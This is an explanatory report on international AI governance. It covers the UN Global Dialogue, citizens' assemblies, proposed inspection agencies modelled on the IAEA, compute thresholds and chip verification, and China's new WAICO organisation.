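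The most practical criticism came from Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, who together had led the session's discussion of safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026) complained that scientists studying AI's risks and diplomats discussing the response had no structured way to talk to each other. The Panel had presented its report in Geneva, but no procedure required anyone to do anything with it. They asked for a formal link before the next session and a trust fund, like the IPCC's, to pay for participants who could not afford to come.

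They also wanted the UN to assemble a common safety baseline from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the G7's code of conduct, the companies' promises from Seoul and UNESCO's recommendation. This would be much quicker than starting again, but several of these texts came from the same small groups that had left out the 118 countries. Those countries would need to make real changes to the baseline before they could regard it as theirs.

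### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The Advisory Body suggested a fund because a vote at the UN does not give a country computing power. It found that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country. It admitted that this was a rough measure, since most such clusters lack the chips that advanced AI needs.

The fund would accept money and gifts in kind from governments and companies, under independent management. It would pay for shared computing time, testing tools, datasets and a library of models. A team in Malawi that wanted to adapt an open model to Chichewa could apply for time on a shared cluster and help with collecting recordings, instead of buying its own chips. The advisers called their aim "a floor under the AI divide" and cautioned that the fund could not guarantee access to the most advanced computing,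 which even rich countries struggled to get.

Guterres later called for $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. That is a small sum by the industry's standards; Reliance, the Indian conglomerate, pledged more than thirty times as much for its own investments around the New Delhi summit.

The fund is still a proposal. Guterres considered voluntary options in a report on financing, and Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* mentions a global fund, a platform to coordinate existing regional funds, and a system for coordinating gifts in kind. Gifts of computing time may be the easiest to obtain, because a cloud company can donate spare capacity and gain future customers. For the same reason, they carry the greatest risk of a conflict of interest. A ministry that has built its health records on one company's donated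 service will find it hard to regulate that company or switch to another. Rules on who may give, and on what terms, would have to be in place before donations begin.

### The next session, in New York

The second Dialogue will take place on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must get governments to agree on the "common understandings" that survived the 2025 negotiations. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests they use the UN Panel's findings to guide the consultations.

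The results will feed into the review of the Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly can also decide whether the Dialogue continues. No session after May has a mandate yet. That gives the co-chairs a reason to produce something useful, but also to avoid any subject that might turn a large group of states against renewal.

### Citizens' assemblies

A government can speak for its people at the UN without consulting them. A citizens' assembly tries to correct this by putting a question to ordinary people chosen by lottery and giving them time to study it.

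*Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* (2024) considers several ways in which citizens around the world could deliberate on AI, with a global assembly as the main model. Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, worked on it with the Iswe Foundation, which promotes global citizens' assemblies. They published it to coincide with the UN summit that adopted the Compact. Tim Davies and Claire Mellier coordinated the work as a design exercise, with a grant from the Omidyar Network. A separate coalition was planning a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly on the world's largest problems, which could include AI.

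No worldwide assembly on AI has taken place yet, but organisers have tried the method on other subjects. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) describes a Global Civic Assembly whose 105 members planned to meet online for 14 three-hour sessions between January and March 2026. Local organisations helped find the members, who worked in groups arranged by time zone. A group of this size can include many kinds of experience but can't represent each country.

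National and regional assemblies on AI have gone further. One of the best documented took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains each step:

1. **Lottery.** Switzerland's statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses. The organisers wrote to all of them, and 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted draw then picked 40, so that the group resembled the population in age, sex, education and political views.
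2. **Learning.** The first day introduced the members to AI and to one another. They agreed on rules for the discussion, such as listening and sharing speaking time.
3. **Deliberation.** Over two weekends they chose five issues: the state's role, education, work, the traceability of AI content, and responsible practices.
4. **Recommendations.** They wrote and approved 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term research funding and labels for work made by humans.

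The draw corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers, but 38% of the final group. The draw could not correct for the roughly 90% of people who never replied, who may well have been less interested in AI or less trusting of institutions.

The questionnaire also asked who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI. Only 7% of respondents chose international organisations, an awkward result for anyone planning a global assembly, while 31% chose the Swiss government and 27% did not know.

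Belgium held a panel of 60 citizens on AI in 2024, while it chaired the Council of the EU. They met over three months and produced nine messages on subjects including the economy, the environment and security. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes these as a general direction, without detailed measures for immediate use. The announcement in Press Club Brussels' *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* acknowledged that some distance remained between the citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act.

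The citizens presented their conclusions on 25 May 2024, four days after EU governments had given the Act their final approval, which made that distance hard to close. Belgium's prime minister thanked them and said, in the Belgian government's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, "Now it is up to us to continue the work", but this committed him to nothing specific. Politicians had even less obligation to act on the Swiss assembly's conclusions, because a university had organised it on its own initiative. No one has clearly traced a law or policy back to either assembly.

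The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes to solve this problem by connecting local and national citizens' assemblies to the Global Dialogue and to the Geneva summit in 2027. The leaders of those meetings would commit in advance to "docking points", moments in the programme when they must hear and consider citizens' conclusions. The plan's backers believe that public participation can break deadlock between governments and companies. The Belgian and Swiss cases give little support for that belief, but they are not a fair test because neither had a docking point. In a better test, a government would promise before the assembly meets to answer each proposal by a fixed date and give reasons for any it rejects.

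### Voice and control

According to the Center on International Cooperation, the broad membership that makes a universal forum legitimate also makes it harder for members to agree on anything substantial. Even if 190 governments did agree on AI, the few states and companies that build frontier models could carry on as before. Neither the Dialogue nor a citizens' assembly can inspect a laboratory, delay a release or demand test results.

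Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic joined the AI for Good Global Commission, which they seem to see as a place of influence. The group has about 44 members, including heads of state and UN officials, and first met in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended. Its stated priority is to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, a worthwhile goal that would require little from the companies' own laboratories.

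Giving more countries a voice can still have practical effects. Governments outside the United States and China buy AI systems, host data centres and decide what may be sold in their markets. If a hundred of them demanded the same safety test before buying a model, a company would have a strong commercial reason to run the test. They would first need to agree on it. A universal forum is a sensible place to find out which governments would join, and a smaller group could then work out the details without waiting for the rest. The common understandings due in 2027 could help if they include even one specific request that governments intend to make of their suppliers.

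## Agencies that would set standards and inspect

Delegates to the Global Dialogue can ask a company how it tests its models, but the company doesn't have to answer. For almost a decade academics have designed agencies that could require an answer, but states have not yet founded any of them. Some would audit governments, others would inspect companies and data centres, and the most ambitious would build advanced AI themselves.

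### Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organisation

*Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (Chidambaram, 2017) called for a single international regulator covering every use of AI. In 2018, Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar in New Zealand, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist in Kentucky, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, where governments, companies and academics would discuss policy and write standards. They wanted it to start early, because changing course hurts a government politically once it has chosen its own policy.

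*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020), a revision of the first paper, also considered how much power the organisation should have. It compared hard law with soft law on six points and found good reasons for both. Violations would be hard to detect and there would be an incentive to cheat, so in the long run states would probably need an organisation that could make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions. But nobody yet knew which rules AI needed, and governments would be slow to hand over decisions or information that affected national security.

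Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted their proposed organisation to start small, with few staff, a neutral host country and non-binding guidance. It might gain legal powers later, as happened when the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade grew into the World Trade Organization. It might also do well without them, like the Basel Committee, an informal group that coordinates banking supervision. Erdélyi and Goldsmith cited Wallach and Marchant's coordinating committee as a similar idea.

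By 2020 they no longer insisted on a new body and thought an existing one could do the job. Their candidates were the OECD's AI observatory, UNESCO, the Global Partnership on AI and a roundtable that met in Dubai. The OECD's programme and the Global Partnership merged in 2024, but none of the four has become a regulator.

### Four institutions compared

Ho and colleagues divided the work among four institutions in 2023 and looked for precedents for each.

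| Institution | Function | Precedents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | IPCC | Little research on future risks, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA | Keeping up with the technology, and giving states a reason to join |
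| Frontier AI Collaborative | Obtain or develop advanced AI and widen access to it | Gavi | Spreading the benefits without spreading dangerous abilities |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out safety research on a large scale | CERN | Getting access to companies' models without draining their safety teams |

Only the Governance Organization would police compliance, and Ho and colleagues left open how intrusive its oversight should be. In the mildest version, states would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could instead audit governments, as the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does when it checks countries' anti-money-laundering laws. In the most intrusive version, inspectors would look for large data centres and visit them. It is harder to get states to agree to the more intrusive versions.

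The organisation would also have to keep revising its scope, because frontier models become ordinary products within a year. Ho and colleagues suggested that a small group of frontier states might have to deal with urgent risks first. A small group decides faster, but states that had no part in writing the rules may be reluctant to adopt them later.

### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would audit states and leave each state to regulate its own companies. It would certify states whose laws met a minimum standard and whose regulators enforced them. The reward for joining would be free trade with other certified states in AI products and the chips used to make them.

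Take an imaginary country, Norvia, with one developer of large models and two big data centres. It would go through five steps:

1. **Law.** Norvia's parliament requires three kinds of licence. The developer needs one for each model that takes more than about 10^24 operations to train, and must describe the data, method and hardware in advance. It needs a second licence to train at that scale at all, which depends on its security and past conduct. Each data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips needs the third, and may not rent them to unlicensed developers.
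2. **Monitoring.** Norvia sets up its own regulator or, if it can't afford one, asks the international organisation to monitor the developer on its behalf. Norvia still imposes any penalties.
3. **Audit.** The organisation reads Norvia's laws and checks whether anyone enforces them. FATF does something similar when it judges countries against 11 intended outcomes.
4. **Trade.** Norvia receives its certificate. Its companies can sell AI products in other certified states, and its data centres can import advanced chips if they also meet the seller's other export rules.
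5. **Enforcement.** In the stricter version of the scheme, Norvia must write the same trade restrictions into its own law. It refuses AI products from uncertified states and sends them no chips.

Suppose a new Norvian government then stops inspecting the data centres. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the scheme from GovAI, an AI policy research centre, lists lax or unenforced rules as reasons to withhold a certificate. Without one, Norvia would lose its chip imports and much of its export market. The ban would cover any goods with uncertified AI in their supply chain, so a Norvian carmaker that had never trained a model could also lose customers, and would have good reason to lobby for the inspections to resume.

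The fifth step deals with a common weakness of treaties. Punishing an offender burdens the punisher, so each state would rather leave it to another. Under the stricter scheme, trade stops automatically unless states act together to prevent it.

Aviation already works partly this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization and can bar the airlines of those that don't. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain some of the decline. Trager and colleagues also report that the share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but concede that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

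An inspector can see which country an aircraft comes from, but would find it much harder to tell whether a foreign company used an uncertified model to help design a brake. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to develop further to deal with software. The scheme also leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so Norvia's army could train a model that the country's licensed developer could not.

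The largest weakness is the size of the leading suppliers. Almost two-thirds of the notable models of 2024 came from the United States. If the United States stayed out, certified states would have to ban products containing American AI, and few would accept the harm to their own economies. The threat of a ban would work well against Norvia but badly against the United States, where most of the risk arises. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. That might make joining more attractive to Washington and Beijing, but it would give them more control over the standards they have to meet.

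Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process, and they wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months. They pointed out that 52 governments had negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month in 1944. The Bletchley summit, held a few months after their paper came out, produced a declaration and a scientific report instead.

### How nuclear safeguards work

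The IAEA goes further than this scheme because its own inspectors enter the facilities. Under its system, known as safeguards, a state first declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors then check the accounts. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of material, receives 100 and ships out 80, it should end with 520. If the inspectors find 512, the operator has to explain the missing 8 kilograms, which could be a measuring error or the start of a weapons programme.

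A state's accounts of its nuclear material cover only what it has declared. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the IAEA combines these accounts with site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Environmental samples can reveal undeclared work by showing traces of material at a site that should have none.

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It refers a violation to the UN Security Council, whose members decide what to do and sometimes disagree for years.

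Chesterman proposed a body on these lines for AI in 2021, and Lagumdžija recommended one to the online congress the same year. In 2023, António Guterres, the Pope and the heads of OpenAI all spoke in favour of something similar. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) sets out one of the fuller designs, an International AI Agency that would monitor companies and their computing clusters and help member states benefit from AI. A separate agreement would support the agency by denying advanced chips to states that ignored its rules, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) supports the IAEA.

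Belfield expected the agency to grow in five stages:

1. National safety institutes test the new frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods.
3. Governments use the AI summits to turn those methods into common safeguards.
4. Someone begins to monitor whether companies and states comply.
5. Auditors try out inspections of data centres.

The institutes have made a fair start on the first two stages. The third depended on the summits, whose hosts shifted their focus to investment and development soon after Belfield wrote.

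### Chips in place of uranium

Most proposals treat advanced AI chips as the equivalent of uranium, because developers need them in large numbers and few companies can make them. Belfield found that each product controlled by the nuclear exporters' group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A registry could give every chip an identity number at the factory and record each sale. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and compare the total with the registry, as nuclear inspectors do with kilograms of uranium.

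Inspectors could also estimate the most computation a cluster can perform by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and the time available. Suppose a site has 1,000 chips that each carry out 10^15 operations a second and are busy 40% of the time. Together they would perform 4 × 10^17 useful operations a second on average, and reach a total of 10^24 in 29 days. If the operator declared only small projects but had kept every chip busy for two months, inspectors would have reason to question the declaration.

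The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker for hidden stocks. Chips give off no radiation, so a warehouse full of them is harder to detect than a store of uranium. They also have many harmless uses, and the same chip can serve a hospital and later train a prohibited model, so counting chips does not show how they were used.

Copied models cause the most trouble for inspectors. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Stolen plutonium shows up as a shortage in the owner's accounts, but a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. Trager and colleagues add that running a model takes far less computing power than building one, so the thief doesn't need a large data centre. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, writes that much of AI, unlike nuclear weapons, becomes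 easy to copy once it has been invented.

Accounting for chips might prevent or delay the training of a dangerous model, but it could not contain the model once trained, so an agency would also have to inspect computer security. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but keeping out a capable state requires the fifth. Even perfect security would not help if a developer chose to publish the model's weights.

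### The critics and the replies

Hatz and Belfield name many of the academics who have debated an "IAEA for AI". Backovsky and Bryson, de Castris and Thomas, and Vermeer are among those who see useful functions in the model, though most writers who favor it also list its limits.

Bodini, Chesterman and Wasil point out that governments don't share a view of AI's dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Belfield replied that the main powers already accepted that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would produce evidence about other dangers. Two years later, he seems partly right. The Security Council has discussed a real incident, but the United States still rejects centralised oversight.

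Stewart, Cha, and Law and Ho doubt that inspectors could follow software that changes quickly and leaves little physical trace. Baker, however, studied how nuclear treaties handled verification and concluded that the difficulties could be reduced to a level inspectors have managed before, provided that inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Belfield similarly distinguishes a finished model, which is intangible, from its training, which takes huge and expensive machines. Both replies are persuasive about training, but neither solves the problem of copied weights, which Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in their own case for controlling chips.

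The IAEA's record is also disputed. Watson wrote in 2023 that the model had "already failed", and Wasil pointed to the agency's trouble with enforcement. Belfield answered that most assessments are favourable, and that 178 of the 193 UN members belong to the agency even though its inspections can be intrusive.

Trager and colleagues point out that under the NPT, the IAEA checks the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. The nearest AI equivalents of the nuclear powers are the United States and China, where inspections would be most needed. Both could also veto action if a case were referred to the UN Security Council. Boudreaux, another of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. He sees no such shared interest in AI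 yet.

Hausenloy and Dennis worry about speed. McNamara counts about 25 years between the first nuclear weapons and the NPT, which took effect in 1970. Belfield is content with slow growth and notes that the IAEA's early safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Belfield's account of how agencies develop is fair, but slow growth suits AI poorly because its leading products last about a year.

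Klyman and Piliero, Sepasspour and Stewart also object that private companies, not governments, lead the field. Belfield thought this manageable because only five to ten very large companies could afford frontier training. Companies and their governments would still worry about protecting their secrets. Trager and colleagues say that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and they fear that AI inspectors could carry techniques from one country's laboratory to another's, so their scheme puts national regulators between the inspectors and the laboratories.

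After the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA began to use information from national intelligence services. To protect its sources, the agency made staff sign confidentiality agreements, showed the material to very few people and punished leaks. Trager and colleagues expect similar precautions to help with AI, but not enough to persuade a leading state to share everything.

### Joint laboratories

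Some proposals would deal with rivalry by putting the competitors in one laboratory. The usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, but the proposals differ a good deal on what the laboratory would do and whether anyone else could do the same work.

Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would leave companies free to build frontier models. Its researchers would study how to make those models reliable and harder to misuse. They could do some of this work with ordinary access to a company's model, including designing tests and looking for ways to break its safeguards. To study how a model works inside, they would need its weights, though an older model's weights might be enough. Staff could hold posts at both the project and a company, so that safety experts wouldn't have to leave the companies building the technology.

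*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a laboratory that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to build the most powerful AI systems. Scientists from every member state would work there in closed buildings on an isolated network. MAGIC would also prepare for emergencies with a "kill switch", a direct line through which officials could tell developers and data centres to stop training a model or withdraw it from use. Regulators would hold drills, which might include taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

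MAGIC would resemble CERN less than the comparison suggests, because it would keep secrets and shut out competitors, while CERN publishes its results and shares its field with other laboratories. A monopoly would remove the commercial race, but everyone would depend on the people who ran it, and a thief would need to break into only one place.

Belfield proposed a partnership between the United States, its allies and their companies. It would start with a pilot project, gradually absorb the remaining frontier projects, and finally reach agreements with adversaries. He thought this would be safer and more legitimate than rival projects by single companies or countries.

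China would probably reject a laboratory that brought it in only after the allies had secured their lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan. The plan, which the United States presented in 1946, would have put an international organisation in control of all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

### Caps on training compute

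Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty with two compute thresholds. Only MAGIC could train a model with more than 10^24 operations, which they put at around the size of ChatGPT. Above a second, lower threshold, a developer would have to prove to a regulator that its model was safe. Smaller models would be exempt from both rules.

Miotti and Wasil took the idea of requiring proof of safety from nuclear power. American regulators allow a reactor only if it would raise the cancer risk of people living nearby by less than 0.1%. But they admit that AI experts do not yet know how to prove that a powerful model is safe. Until experts can, the requirement would work much like a ban on models in the middle band.

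Miotti and Wasil hoped that most major AI powers would sign within a year of the Bletchley summit. Six months after the summit, governments and companies met in Seoul and agreed on voluntary safety frameworks. Miotti and Wasil had already rejected that approach because it lets a company carry on until someone shows that its model is dangerous.

Any compute threshold becomes less strict as researchers learn to get the same capability from less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) estimates that the computation needed falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a capability that needs C operations today will need C/6^t after t years. The table shows this decline for a capability that initially needs 10^26 operations. The last column gives the training time on the 1,000-chip site described above.

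| Years later | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days |

After two years, a developer could reach the same capability with less than 3% of the original computation. If the legal limit were still 10^26 operations, a company could use half that amount, stay within the law and get a result that would have required 1.8 × 10^27 operations at the start. Inspectors would also have more and more sites to check, because sites once too small to matter would become large enough to reach that capability.

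The sixfold figure is an estimate, and progress may vary across capabilities. In 2023 Ho and colleagues cited a slower rate, with the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falling tenfold every two years, including the effects of both cheaper chips and better methods. A fixed threshold would become weaker over time at either rate.

In 2024 Belfield described 10^26 operations as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule using that threshold would therefore have missed most of the year's models from one of the leading developers. Kaplan also said that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation behind Claude,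 so a regulator who relied on public estimates might have thought the rule was working.

Legislators could lower the compute threshold every year. To keep covering models with the same capability, they would have to divide it by six each time, and the rule would soon cover many small developers. Belfield wanted the threshold to rise, so that it applied only to the few largest models. A single threshold cannot do this and also keep covering the same capability. A threshold based on what a model can do is closer to what regulators care about, but they often learn this only after the model is trained or even released. A compute threshold is best used as an early filter for choosing which projects to examine first, with regulators then using capability tests to decide what happens next. The filter should be set well below 10^26.

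Belfield warned that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly, which they have. But Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to try out ideas. This is a reason to license developers according to their total stock of chips as well as the size of any single model. The licences Trager and colleagues propose for companies and data centres come close to that.

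*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on a 2025 draft agreement that aims to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The draft combines controls on chips with limits on research, because better data and algorithms would keep AI advancing even if computing power stopped growing. Inspection might be somewhat easier because few people can currently advance the frontier, and they need computing power to test their ideas. But inspectors would have to decide whether a paper on cheaper training broke the treaty, and such decisions could extend far into ordinary science. Inspectors will also learn less from monitoring human experts as AI systems take over more of the research.

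### What inspectors can check today

Verification involves several jobs, and they are at very different stages:

| What inspectors want to know | How they could find out | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Are the declared chips where the state says they are? | Site visits and serial numbers | Feasible now, but needs many staff |
| What did those chips compute? | Recordings of data traffic, tests of individual chips | Still in research |
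| Does the state have undeclared chips? | Sales records, satellite images, intelligence | Partial at best |
| Has anyone copied the weights? | Security audits, which can reduce the risk | No reliable check |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as ready for use. It cites Barnett and colleagues, who found no technical obstacle to periodic visits to data centres. But inspectors see only what is there on the day, and an agency could not afford to station people everywhere. Brundage and colleagues describe a much stricter audit, with short-notice inspections, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. They judge it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

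Finding out what a cluster has computed is harder, because the owner will not want a rival state to read its data. Belfield describes a proposal by Shavit in which an auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too late may be busy with an undeclared project. The auditor learns whether the chip was in use but nothing about its work.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that passes in and out of a cluster. The recording equipment would sit outside the chips, so two rival governments would not have to trust the same processor. Inspectors would then have to compare the recording with the owner's declaration. The method would not help with undeclared clusters.

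*How to Catch a GPU* catalogues technical methods for verifying and enforcing agreements, but it covers only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards and ordinary processors that consumers buy. It is still unclear whether someone could break an agreement by using enough consumer chips. Negotiators would need to know this before choosing which chips to register, because a treaty that tracked every gaming computer would be unworkable.

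The catalogue also considers only whether a method works technically, and sets aside law, commerce and sovereignty. Those may be the larger obstacles, since even well-equipped inspectors need permission to enter a data centre. Two governments could test how serious these obstacles are, at little expense, by each declaring one data centre and letting the other's inspectors count the chips.

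## China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a standing body based in Shanghai. Its main purpose is to help developing countries obtain and use AI. This is an easier task than inspection, and no government has yet founded an AI agency with inspectors. China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has made most of the offers that attract members.

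### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 proposal

Chinese president Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two of the initiative's principles: that each state should decide for itself how to deploy AI, and that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN so that poorer countries can catch up. In 2024 China added a plan to give developing countries equipment and expertise, according to *China’s WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order* in India's World.

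Chinese diplomats also worked inside the UN. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) recounts that the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution without a vote in 2024. The resolution linked AI to sustainable development and national sovereignty. The group behind it, which China and Zambia chair, has eighty members, including some UN agencies, and runs AI seminars for developing countries.

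Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. He also presented a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which covered safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development, and called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI. Li gave few details of the new organisation. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join. By the time WAICO was founded a year later, training and industrial cooperation had moved ahead of the guidelines.

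### The founding agreement

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference opened. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the summary in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) places it outside the UN system.

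A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organisations as observers. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July. The table follows SESEC's regional grouping, which counts Russia as Asian.

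| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
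| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

None of these 37 countries belongs to the EU or the G7. A Chinese government-linked centre estimated that they account for nearly half of the world's land and population, though China alone has about 1.4 billion people. The list does include countries missing from earlier bodies. Only six African states had joined any of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisers counted in 2024, so at least seven of WAICO's thirteen African members had joined none.

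Thirty-eight countries had signed up by November, when China's legislature approved the agreement. China was the first founding member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational.

Before WAICO was founded, Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for formal structure. It would now earn two or three, for its written agreement, its list of members and, once it has staff, its Secretariat. Funding is a larger gap than structure. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute on Asian affairs, wrote in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little was known about how WAICO would be funded or how it would function. If China provides most of the funding, other members will find it hard to overrule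 it in the Council, whatever the voting rules.

### What members get

WAICO has three priorities. The first is to build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI with suppliers, for example by helping a farm ministry find a company that makes a tool for spotting crop disease. The third is to support the UN by helping to carry out its Global Digital Compact and development goals.

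Xi made the most specific offers in his speech to the conference on 17 July. China would provide 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and open cooperation centres with the African Union, ASEAN (the Southeast Asian bloc) and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies). It would also help 30 countries install MAZU, a weather-warning system that uses AI, according to *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative* by Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service.

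The training programme offers only 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's other 37 members if nobody else received any. That could make a difference to a ministry in Lesotho but not to Indonesia. China also made these offers to developing countries in general, and it already ran similar centres with BRICS and Laos. Blablová's description of WAICO as mostly a "container" for existing bilateral work fits what China has announced so far.

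Computing power would be worth more to many members, but China's own laboratories are short of chips, so the government is unlikely to give many away. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write that Chinese engineers told them Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading ones. China's most advanced models were still trained largely on American-designed chips, which the laboratories used through partners abroad.

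China can be more generous with open models, which are cheap and already popular. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, reported that use of Chinese models reached 25 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) in the last week of June 2026, 78% more than use of American models. But countries can download open models without joining WAICO. Membership could bring help installing a model, adapting it to local languages and training the people who run it.

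China's supply of open models may not last. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in CEIAS's collection that companies giving away their models can't charge much for them, and that fierce competition in China has also squeezed profits. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on its most advanced models, though laboratory heads told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to stop releasing open models. A government that had already downloaded a model could keep using it after a ban but would miss later versions and security fixes.

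### Standards and influence

WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards and making AI systems work together, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several Central Asian states. The standards work may matter more in the long run than the training. For example, if a port in Kenya and a shipping company in Brazil both use AI agents to handle customs forms, the agents need a shared way to identify themselves and exchange documents. If Chinese companies write that standard, their products will fit it from the start and competitors will have to change theirs.

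At the same conference, China released a separate initiative on trust and connections between AI agents. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation calls China's approach "selective shaping", meaning that it concentrates on standards, training and coalition-building, where it has an advantage, and leaves the rest of AI governance alone.

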